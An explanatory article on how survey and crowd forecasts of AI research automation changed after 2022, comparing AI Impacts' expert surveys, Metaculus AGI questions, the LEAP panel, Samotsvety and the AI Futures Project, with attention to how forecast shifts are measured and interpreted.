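# How survey and crowd forecasts of AI research automation changed after 2022

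## What was forecast and how a shift is measured

Forecasts of AI research automation estimate when AI systems will do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, or how likely that is. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked several hundred AI researchers when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job. It asked a larger group the same question in October 2023, and the predicted dates were decades earlier. Other organisations have collected similar forecasts from users of prediction websites and from people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, though mostly about broader milestones that would include research automation.

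The automation of AI research attracts interest largely because it could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems that do most AI research speed up the development of their successors. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The significance of a changed forecast depends on who answered, the exact milestone and how the years are counted.

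### Three kinds of source

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each round, the organisers write individually to a fresh sample of people who recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the survey had 738 respondents in 2022, from two conferences, and 2,778 in 2023, from five conferences and a journal. About one in six of the people contacted replied. Most respondents see only a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those from 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

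ESPAI is good for comparing the opinion of a whole field across years, but poor at dating a change. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters on AI risk all appeared between August 2022 and October 2023, and the survey cannot separate their effects. Its results are also slow to come out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written in 2025 by the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, still described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, therefore had to treat the October 2023 answers as the latest large expert survey.

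On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it on any day. The site combines these forecasts into a single community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones. Because the record is continuous, an analyst can look for a jump in the week of a particular model release. But users come and go, so the forecasters may differ from one year to the next.

A panel solves that problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since mid-2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

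In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' mean forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Surveying two fresh samples instead of the same panel would have shown the small average rise but not these individual changes. However, LEAP is too new to have answers from before ChatGPT, and this question concerns AI's overall impact, of which research automation is at most a part.

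### The milestones, from most to least direct

The ESPAI question about AI researchers comes closest to the subject. Respondents estimate when the occupation "AI researcher" will become fully automatable, which means that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the milestone can arrive years before any laboratory lays off researchers. A system that did nine-tenths of a researcher's work would not count, though it might change the pace of research considerably. Respondents in 2023 skipped this question more often than any other, but 90% of those who saw it answered.

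The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had earlier used a numerical milestone, the "superhuman coder". To reach it, a company would have to be able to run, on 5% of its computing budget, 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as its best engineer. That definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing them. The Automated Coder is also limited to engineering, so a company could reach it while people still decided what to investigate.

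ESPAI also contains pieces of research work small enough to check. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks bear on research automation:

- **Fine-tuning a language model.** From a one-sentence description, the system downloads an open-source model and trains it further, so that its score on a chosen benchmark improves.
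- **Replicating a paper.** The system repeats a study from a leading machine-learning conference, to the standards of an established reproducibility challenge.
- **Running a study.** From a one-sentence research question, the system does the research and writes a paper that such a conference could accept.

In each case the system gets no further human input. The last covers most of a researcher's job apart from finding the question. AI Impacts added all three in 2023, so there are no forecasts from before ChatGPT to compare them with.

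LEAP used indicators to forecast AI research automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP's late 2025 round on AI research and development, which included a question on how accurately models would solve the hard problems of a programming benchmark. Skill at such problems is useful to an AI that improves AI, but it is only one part of research.

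The other forecasts in the record are proxies for AI research automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the best-known ESPAI milestone, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when the same is true of every occupation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Metaculus has two long-running questions on it, one with easier tests and one with harder tests that include robotics. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so their answers depend on how they expect other panelists to judge the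 technology as well as on how they expect it to develop.

HLMI and FAOL can mislead as stand-ins for the automation of AI research because HLMI depends on the slowest task to be automated and FAOL on the slowest occupation. HLMI includes wiring a house and folding laundry, so slower progress than expected on robot hands should push its forecast date back, even if AI systems are already running experiments on their own. AI research is mostly done at a keyboard and may be automated well before either milestone is reached. By definition, it can't be automated later, because HLMI covers the tasks in AI research and FAOL covers the occupation of AI researcher.

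The survey answers break this rule. In the 2023 results, the 50% date for automating the AI researcher falls after the date for HLMI, though before the one for FAOL. The HLMI and FAOL dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, but respondents put them at 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Slow adoption is not a safe explanation, because the ESPAI wording tells respondents to disregard adoption for both milestones, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

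Subtracting a few years from the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not give a forecast of research automation. The size of a shift does not carry over from one question to another either. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years closer. The direction was the same, and it is safer to infer than the size when one forecast is used as a proxy for another.

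### Median date and remaining time

The usual summary of such a forecast is its median date, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In ESPAI, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the number of years, while the other half receive fixed numbers of years and supply the probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average crosses 50% as the median date. Respondents may well not have named that year themselves.

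Remaining time is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the median date. The two measures are easy to confuse because remaining time shrinks as time passes, even when the forecast stays the same. If a person answers "2060" every year, the remaining time falls by a year each time, but the person hasn't revised the forecast. A person who answers "in about 20 years" every year keeps moving the date later.

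The ESPAI forecast of the time until HLMI fell from about 37 years in mid-2022 to about 24 years in the October 2023 survey, some 14 months later.

| HLMI forecast | Median date | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2060 | about 37 years |
| October 2023, if the date had stayed put | 2060 | about 36 years |
| October 2023, if researchers had again said "37 years" | 2061 | about 37 years |
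| October 2023, as it turned out | 2047 | about 24 years |

The remaining time fell by 13 years, of which a little over one is elapsed time and just under 12 are revision. (The median dates lie 13 years apart because of rounding to whole years.) Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the remaining time still fell by roughly seven years, six of which were elapsed time. A chart of remaining time alone would misleadingly suggest that researchers had become noticeably more bullish over that period.

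The questions with fixed years can also mislead when survey rounds are compared. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the years are counted from the day of the survey, so "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in one round and by 2033 in the next. Someone who gave the same probability both times had therefore pushed the forecast back slightly. Comparing forecasts for the same calendar year requires the fitted curves.

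The forecast date also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, pooling HLMI with FAOL and taking the median of the respondents' curves where AI Impacts had taken the mean. This gave a 50% date of 2073. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, which suggests that any single year is a rough estimate. A shift between rounds is meaningful only if the analyst treats both rounds the same way, as Grace and colleagues did.

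### Changed minds, changed samples, changed wording

Suppose the median has moved and the elapsed time is out of the way. It still does not follow that anyone changed their mind.

The sample may have changed. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest did. If their share of the field grew by ten percentage points, the combined date would move very roughly a year earlier, even if no individual changed their view. The 2023 survey also included four venues that the 2022 survey did not, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the old venues with those from the new ones. Their 50% dates differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and by less than half a year for the AI-researcher question. The difference for FAOL was about six years, which is not trivial but is small compared with the 48-year shift.

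This check covers only venues. The people who published in 2022, and the minority of them who replied, may have differed from their 2021 counterparts in unmeasured ways. Still, only an enormous difference in make-up could produce the HLMI result. About four in ten of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023 had been undergraduates in Asia. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had been, that difference would account for only about four of the 13 years. Most of the shift probably came from researchers changing their minds, though ESPAI's data cannot show that any particular researcher did.

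Question wording can move a median forecast by more than the whole revision since 2022. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a median of 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts's rounds can still be compared with each other because each one divides respondents evenly between the two versions. Comparisons between different surveys lack this safeguard, so an apparent shift may only reflect a change of question.

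Sometimes the milestone changes within a single forecast series. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Around the same time, the group replaced its "superhuman coder" milestone with the "Automated Coder". The new milestone is somewhat easier to reach, which by itself should have made the forecast earlier, so the change in definition cannot explain the later forecast.

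In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no delays from, for example, government action to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. This change is harder to discount because ruling out such delays can only bring a forecast date closer, regardless of what has happened in AI.

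The clearest evidence that a forecaster has changed their mind is two forecasts of the same milestone, made by the same person at different times. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder. About three months later, his median was mid-2028. The AI Futures Project published his reasons with the forecast, including faster growth in the length of software tasks that models could complete. Few forecasters leave such a record, and one person's revision is weak evidence about a field of thousands.

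Forecasters underreact when they revise a forecast by less than the new evidence warrants, and overreact when they revise it by more. The size of a revision alone doesn't show whether they did either, because even a 13-year revision is an underreaction if the evidence justified 20 years, and even a six-month revision is an overreaction if the evidence was noise.

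## Forecasting platforms from 2020 to the release of GPT-4

Metaculus users were forecasting the arrival of general AI almost three years before ChatGPT, so their record can show which events moved the forecasts. The forecasts changed fastest in the spring of 2022. Between March 2022 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November, the forecast dates on the site's two main AGI questions each moved at least 14 years earlier. Both questions are proxies for the automation of AI research, because a system could meet their terms without doing any.

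### The weak and strong AGI questions

The Metaculus user Anthony opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its full text. The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Its terms also appear in a prediction market of the same name on Manifold. For each question, forecasters predict when a system that can pass four tests will become publicly known.

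| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell programs from people in typed conversation | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges do their best to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set covering many fields of expertise |
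| Math and programming | Matches the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solves 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each |
| Games and robotics | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

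A single system has to pass all four tests. It must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, so a bundle of specialised programs does not qualify. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass settles the question. If people disagree about the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

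The date therefore depends on which test AI systems pass last. The weak question could stay open even after a laboratory built excellent AI research assistants, if none of them could learn an old video game quickly enough. Progress in language models alone cannot resolve the strong question, which requires robotics.

### How new users can move the date

The Metaculus community prediction is a median of users' latest forecasts. Metaculus designed it to respond to a broad change of opinion but hardly at all to a few outliers. An old forecast counts until the user revises or withdraws it.

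Recent forecasts count for far more than old ones. If the standing forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, forecast *n* has a weight proportional to e^√n. The weak question had 354 forecasters in mid-April 2022, so the newest 24 or so forecasts held half of the total weight.

A month earlier, the question had 284 forecasters. If the 70 newcomers had all forecast after everyone else, they would have held nearly nine-tenths of the weight despite being only a fifth of the forecasters. Their real share of the weight was smaller, because existing users who revised their forecasts in those weeks also gained weight. Still, the community prediction can drop by years even if no earlier forecaster changes their mind.

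### Two series, often a decade apart

The two questions are easy to confuse because people call both "the Metaculus AGI forecast". The best-known forecasts, 2032 as of November 2020 and 2036 as of April 2022, are both for the weak question. They come from Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, and the comments below it.

Metaculus's forecast date for the strong question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article published soon after GPT-4's release, reports that both this date and the weak question's date moved earlier.

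Another figure for the strong question is 2039, which Epoch AI, a research institute, recorded on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT was released. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts includes both this figure and another forecast from January 2023, so readers can easily assume that both date from 2023.

Several people happened to record the figures in between. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), on the blog New Savanna, includes a log of the weak question's figures. Gaensbauer (2022) asked other forum users for figures in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, and one replied with the medians of both questions. Hadshar (2023) gives both medians as of 31 October 2022 in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

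| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August and November 2020 | 2032 | – | comments under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | comments under Leong |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | reply to Gaensbauer |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
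| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The spring 2023 figures roughly match those in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023). On 24 March, Leong rounded the remaining time to a little over two years for the weak question and about ten for the strong one.

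The earliest forecasts are the least reliable. Only about 20 people had forecast on the weak question when the crowd's estimate was 2050. The estimate later fell to 2032. OpenAI published GPT-3 between those two readings, in May 2020, but a few new forecasters could have caused the same drop.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. In October 2022, when the strong question's median was 2039, the community prediction gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2193.

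### The fall of early 2022

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander called the April drop the sharpest correction in the weak question's history and matched it to three pieces of news. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published on 29 March 2022, suggested that laboratories could train better models with the same computing power. Google's language model PaLM followed on 4 April, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April.

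The weak question's forecast date moved from the early 2040s in March to 2036 by 12 April and January 2032 by 21 April. On the afternoon of 19 April, it moved by about five months in under three hours, according to New Savanna.

DeepMind's Gato appeared on 12 May, too late to have caused the April drop, though people often list it with these systems. It may have contributed to the next change, when the forecast date moved another three years earlier between 21 April and 19 June. Gato used a single network to play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm, which is close to the kind of unified system that both questions require.

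The size of the drop is harder to explain than its timing. Alexander did not think the new systems were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he counted four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. Yet this time forecasters had cut their estimate of the remaining time from about 20 years to about 10.

The drop also looks smaller against the longer record. Between November 2020 and October 2021, the weak question's date moved 15 years later while language models kept improving. One commenter under Leong's 2022 post wondered whether this was because GPT-4 had not been announced. By late April 2022 the date had returned to its November 2020 value, and only the readings from June onwards were clearly earlier than those of 2020.

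The decline began before the spring releases. The weak question's date had moved from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 by about March. Commenters discussing *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on the forum LessWrong plotted the strong question's dates and saw a similar pattern, with a slow rise through 2021 followed by a steep fall. One of them placed the turn in December 2021, before any of the releases usually credited with the decline. Another thought the data too noisy to identify the month, but suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, had begun to attract attention around then.

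People in the same discussion also extrapolated the trend to estimate when the forecast date would equal the current date. A straight line through the whole series gave October 2025, and one through the forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. The question had not resolved by either date, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median of 2033 in February 2026.

### Changed minds or new forecasters

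Alexander had another explanation for the April drop. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had written at the start of the month that AI would probably kill everyone relatively soon. The post contained little new about dates, but it frightened readers. Alexander, who admitted to some panic himself, worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close-knit group adopt a view because others hold it.

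The number of forecasters is consistent with this. One commenter under Leong's 2022 post estimated that about 60 people had joined the weak question within a few days. Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily, so an influx of this size was large enough to produce the drop on its own. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, distinguished between old forecasters who moved their dates and new forecasters who arrived with earlier ones. He argued that both would be equally informative in a market with real money, but that on a forecasting site the arrival of new forecasters might only change who was answering.

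The later readings show no sign of the shift wearing off, as a short-lived panic would have. The weak question's date moved ten weeks later in late June and early July, then moved earlier again, reaching 2028 by the end of October. The strong question's date also moved earlier, from 2045 in April to about 2040.

However, a lasting change in who was forecasting would have looked much the same in the medians. By spring 2023, 747 people had forecast on the weak question, more than twice as many as in April 2022. Newcomers may also have had good reasons for their forecasts, especially if they joined because they had read the new papers. Separating the two explanations would require the forecasting histories of individual users.

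### What was left for ChatGPT and GPT-4

Nine days after ChatGPT came out, New Savanna checked the weak question and concluded that any effect of the release was small. The forecast date was 30 October 2027, compared with some time in 2028 at the end of October 2022. By spring 2023 it was January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March.

Between about March 2022 and spring 2023, the forecast date for the weak question moved nearly 17 years earlier. Less than a fifth of that shift happened after 31 October 2022, the last reading before ChatGPT's release. Over those later months, however, the remaining time roughly halved, from between five and six years to just under three, and less than half a year of that drop was due to the passage of time. Counting the shift in years understates this later change, because a date five or six years away cannot move another ten years earlier.

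The strong question's date moved from 2040 to October 2031 in the roughly five months after the end of October 2022. That is a large revision for such a short period, although it makes up only about a third of the question's total fall of nearly 26 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the two readings, so the

 revision can't be divided between them. The weak question's small response in early December suggests that GPT-4 mattered more, but forecasters may have needed a few months with ChatGPT before they revised.

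AI researchers seem to have revised their forecasts later than Metaculus users did. The 13-year shift that Grace and colleagues found in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came after the summer of 2022, and the Metaculus forecast had already dropped that April.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that chose most of its members for their accuracy on forecasting sites, published AGI forecasts shortly before and shortly after ChatGPT's release. Mostly the same people took part both times, so any shift between the forecasts is less likely to reflect a change in who was forecasting.

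In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) combined the answers of 11 members and put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. The FTX Foundation, which had requested the forecasts, defined AGI as any AI systems that transform the world about as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would.

Eight members met again on 21 January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) reports average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. On average, members put the date by which the probability reaches 50% at 2041, with individual answers between 2034 and 2060. The group's probability had therefore risen from 32% by late 2042 to roughly 50% by about the same date. Samotsvety described its old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which is accurate for 2100 but understates the change for the next 20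 years.

The definition of AGI had also changed, to a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. At least half of the judges had to rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety told its members to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases.

It is unclear whether the change made the milestone easier or harder to reach. A system might pass for human in conversation before it transformed the economy, which would make the date earlier. But the group noted that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely valuable, which would make the date later. Some of the shift may therefore come from the wording.

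The group gave three reasons for its higher probabilities:

- Its members had had more time to work through the arguments, including the possibility that they mostly heard arguments from one side.
- They relied less on general base rates, such as how often long-sought technologies arrive in a given period, and more on direct questions. These included how AI might progress year by year, and whether a slowdown or a war over Taiwan would interrupt it.
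- They had spent a lot of time using the latest systems and had seen other people build new applications on them. Microsoft was also in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

Only the last of these is a response to events, and Samotsvety did not name ChatGPT. Epoch AI, which had asked for the January update, thought the move away from base rates was a large factor. Samotsvety's shift is therefore good evidence that experienced forecasters changed their minds that winter, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the change.

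### What these forecasts say about research automation

David Mathers pointed out in a comment on Leong's 2023 post that the Metaculus tests "don't require anything inherently transformative", such as automating scientific research. The tests are benchmarks chosen in the hope that they would correlate with the abilities people care about. Of the eight tests, the programming problems in the strong question are the closest to an AI researcher's work, but they are short exercises with known answers.

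The two Metaculus questions are looser proxies for research automation than HLMI because they don't set a latest date for it, as HLMI does. A system could pass all the tests in the weak question and still be useless in a laboratory. A system that could run a laboratory's experiments could also be unable to assemble a model car, as the other question requires. An early date on either question is therefore evidence about research automation only to the extent that general AI progress drives both performance on the tests and research automation.

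The community prediction had also done badly on AI questions up to then. In another comment on the 2023 post, Vasco Grilo listed its Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A year before AI questions were settled, the average score was 0.254, no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, compared with 0.145 for questions on all topics. Only 13 AI questions had been open long enough to count, and they had yes-or-no answers, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of dates decades away.

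The person who wrote up Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts gave little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts because the site rewards quick answers to many questions. He guessed that fewer than one in five of the people forecasting AI on the site had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk.

Metaculus had a question closer to AI research automation, on when AI systems would be capable of developing AI software. According to the reply to Gaensbauer, its median on 20 April 2022 was 2032, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2026 to 2045. The figures for the weak question that day were almost identical, with a median of 2032 and a range from 2026 to 2044. But the software milestone was also modest. It required an AI system to build a programming system that could in turn write a speech-recognition program from scratch, and some commenters argued that existing systems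 could already do this.

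## What surveyed AI researchers changed between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts began its 2022 survey of AI researchers on 12 June, after the Metaculus dates had fallen. The researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was still almost the same as in 2016. It moved 13 years earlier only in the October 2023 survey. The forecast for full automation of the AI researcher's occupation moved by about two decades.

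### The two surveys

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran until 3 August 2022 and covered researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The organisers randomly split these researchers with another survey team and contacted about 4,271 of them, of whom 17% responded. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at those two conferences or four other venues. They had 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of recipients replied.

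AI Impacts first tested whether payment would increase responses by offering $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. Those offered payment replied more often, and AI Impacts then offered everyone the money. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the questionnaire, up from 73% in 2022.

Far fewer people answered any one question than took the survey. AI Impacts had 461 usable answers on HLMI in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The forecasts about AI researchers come from a smaller group, 202 people in 2022 and 774 in 2023. This group gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL).

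Each respondent answered questions in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing throughout the survey. The fixed years were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, except for HLMI, where the last was 40. This was a mistake from the 2016 survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency between surveys.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards certainty, often with a long tail. Two numbers determine its shape, and AI Impacts chooses them to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three stated probabilities.

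If F₁(t) to F_N(t) are the probabilities that N respondents' curves give for year t, the combined forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Suppose one respondent's curve gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another's gives 10%. The combined curve, F(t), reaches 50% in 2050, so that year is the combined median date, even though neither respondent gave a 50% chance by then.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round and applied the same method to the answers of 352 researchers. The combined forecasts from the three rounds are as follows.

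| Milestone and probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016, and some of the 48-year shift may be due to an unusually late forecast in 2022. From 2016 to 2023, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved by more similar amounts, with HLMI 14 years earlier and FAOL 22 years earlier.

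Both 10% dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, so researchers had not become more inclined to expect very early arrival by a given calendar year. The change was in the middle of the distribution.

### The AI-researcher question

Grace and colleagues plot the median dates for the AI-researcher question but do not print them. In 2023, respondents expected this milestone later than solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which they put 27 years away, and earlier than FAOL, so its date falls between 2050 and 2116. In a blog post on the results, AI Impacts wrote that AI researchers were now expected to be automatable "a quarter of a century earlier than in 2022", which would put the 2022 date after 2075. AI researcher was also the only one of the four occupations with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016, as the other three had moved later.

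A statistical test on the fixed-probabilities half of the sample gives a more exact figure. Some respondents answered "never", which AI Impacts coded in 2023 as 100 million years, and this makes an ordinary mean useless. For example, Adamczewski calculates that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. To avoid this problem, Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means, which leave out a share of the highest and lowest answers. The trimmed mean for the occupation of AI researcher fell by 21.8 years between the two surveys, with a confidence interval from 8.6 to 35.1 years.

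This fall is in the number of years remaining, because respondents answered in years from the day of the survey. Where someone typed a calendar year instead, the organisers subtracted 2022 or 2023 from it. The second round took place a little over a year after the first, so the forecast date itself moved 20 to 21 years earlier. The "quarter of a century" figure is larger, probably because it comes from the combined curves, which include both framings and everyone's answers.

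| Milestone | Fall in remaining time (years) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| An occupation the respondent expects to be among the last automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

The remaining time for truck drivers did not fall, so the forecast date in this half of the sample moved about a year later. On the combined curves, the dates for all four occupations moved earlier. The two results do not conflict much, because the test can't distinguish a small move in either direction from no change.

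The AI-researcher result is statistically solid (p = 0.0066) but imprecise. The data are consistent with a true shift of 10 years or of 30. Only about 200 people received the occupation questions in 2022, and the test uses only the half who had the fixed-probabilities framing, so the baseline for ESPAI's most direct measure of research automation is roughly a hundred answers.

The forecast date is harder to trust than the direction of the shift. In 2023, respondents expected AI to do research much sooner when AI Impacts described it as a task rather than as an occupation. They gave 12 years for replicating a machine-learning paper and 19 years, or about 2042, for running a study and writing it up to conference standard. The 2042 date is at least eight years earlier than the one for the occupation. Some of the gap may be real, because a researcher also chooses the questions, supervises people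 and judges other people's work. But respondents generally give later dates for occupations than for tasks, as the gap between FAOL and HLMI shows.

AI Impacts also told people forecasting HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but gave no such instruction for the occupation questions. A respondent who feared a war or a long halt to research could reasonably have allowed for that in the date they gave for AI researchers.

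Researchers may also rate their own work as unusually hard to automate. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own field. It received 91 answers, more than the sciences or healthcare. If this is a bias, it was presumably present in both years, so it would distort the forecast dates more than the size of the shift between 2022 and 2023.

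### Why distant milestones moved further

Most of the survey concerns narrower abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. AI Impacts asked about 32 of these tasks in both rounds. The median dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. It seems odd that this shift was so small when researchers moved their forecast for the automation of everything 13 years earlier.

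The dates for the tasks moved less partly because they were already near. In 2023 respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, and a date that close cannot move decades earlier. Comparing proportions is fairer. The remaining time fell by about a third for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and FAOL (from roughly 142 years to 93). A task that was ten years away in mid-2022, and whose date moved by the average amount, was just under eight years away in October 2023. That is a fall of a little over a fifth, and more than half of it was simply time passing. The near tasks therefore moved less even in proportion, but the difference is much smaller than comparing 13 years with one suggests.

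A second reason is that when the combined curve is nearly flat around 50%, a small rise in probability moves the median date a long way. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the 2023 curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 (close to the published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Because it takes seven centuries to gain those 30 points, it can't be very far above 50% by 2164, when the 2022 curve reached 50%. The 48-year shift in the median, from 2164 to 2116, may therefore reflect a rise of ten percentage points or less in the probability for any given year.

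The same reasoning gives a similar answer for HLMI. The 2023 curve rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110. If it rose evenly, it would reach 56% in 2060, the year the 2022 curve reached 50%. Such curves flatten as they climb, so the true figure is probably a bit higher. The HLMI and FAOL revisions may have been about equally large changes of opinion, even though they differ greatly when measured in years.

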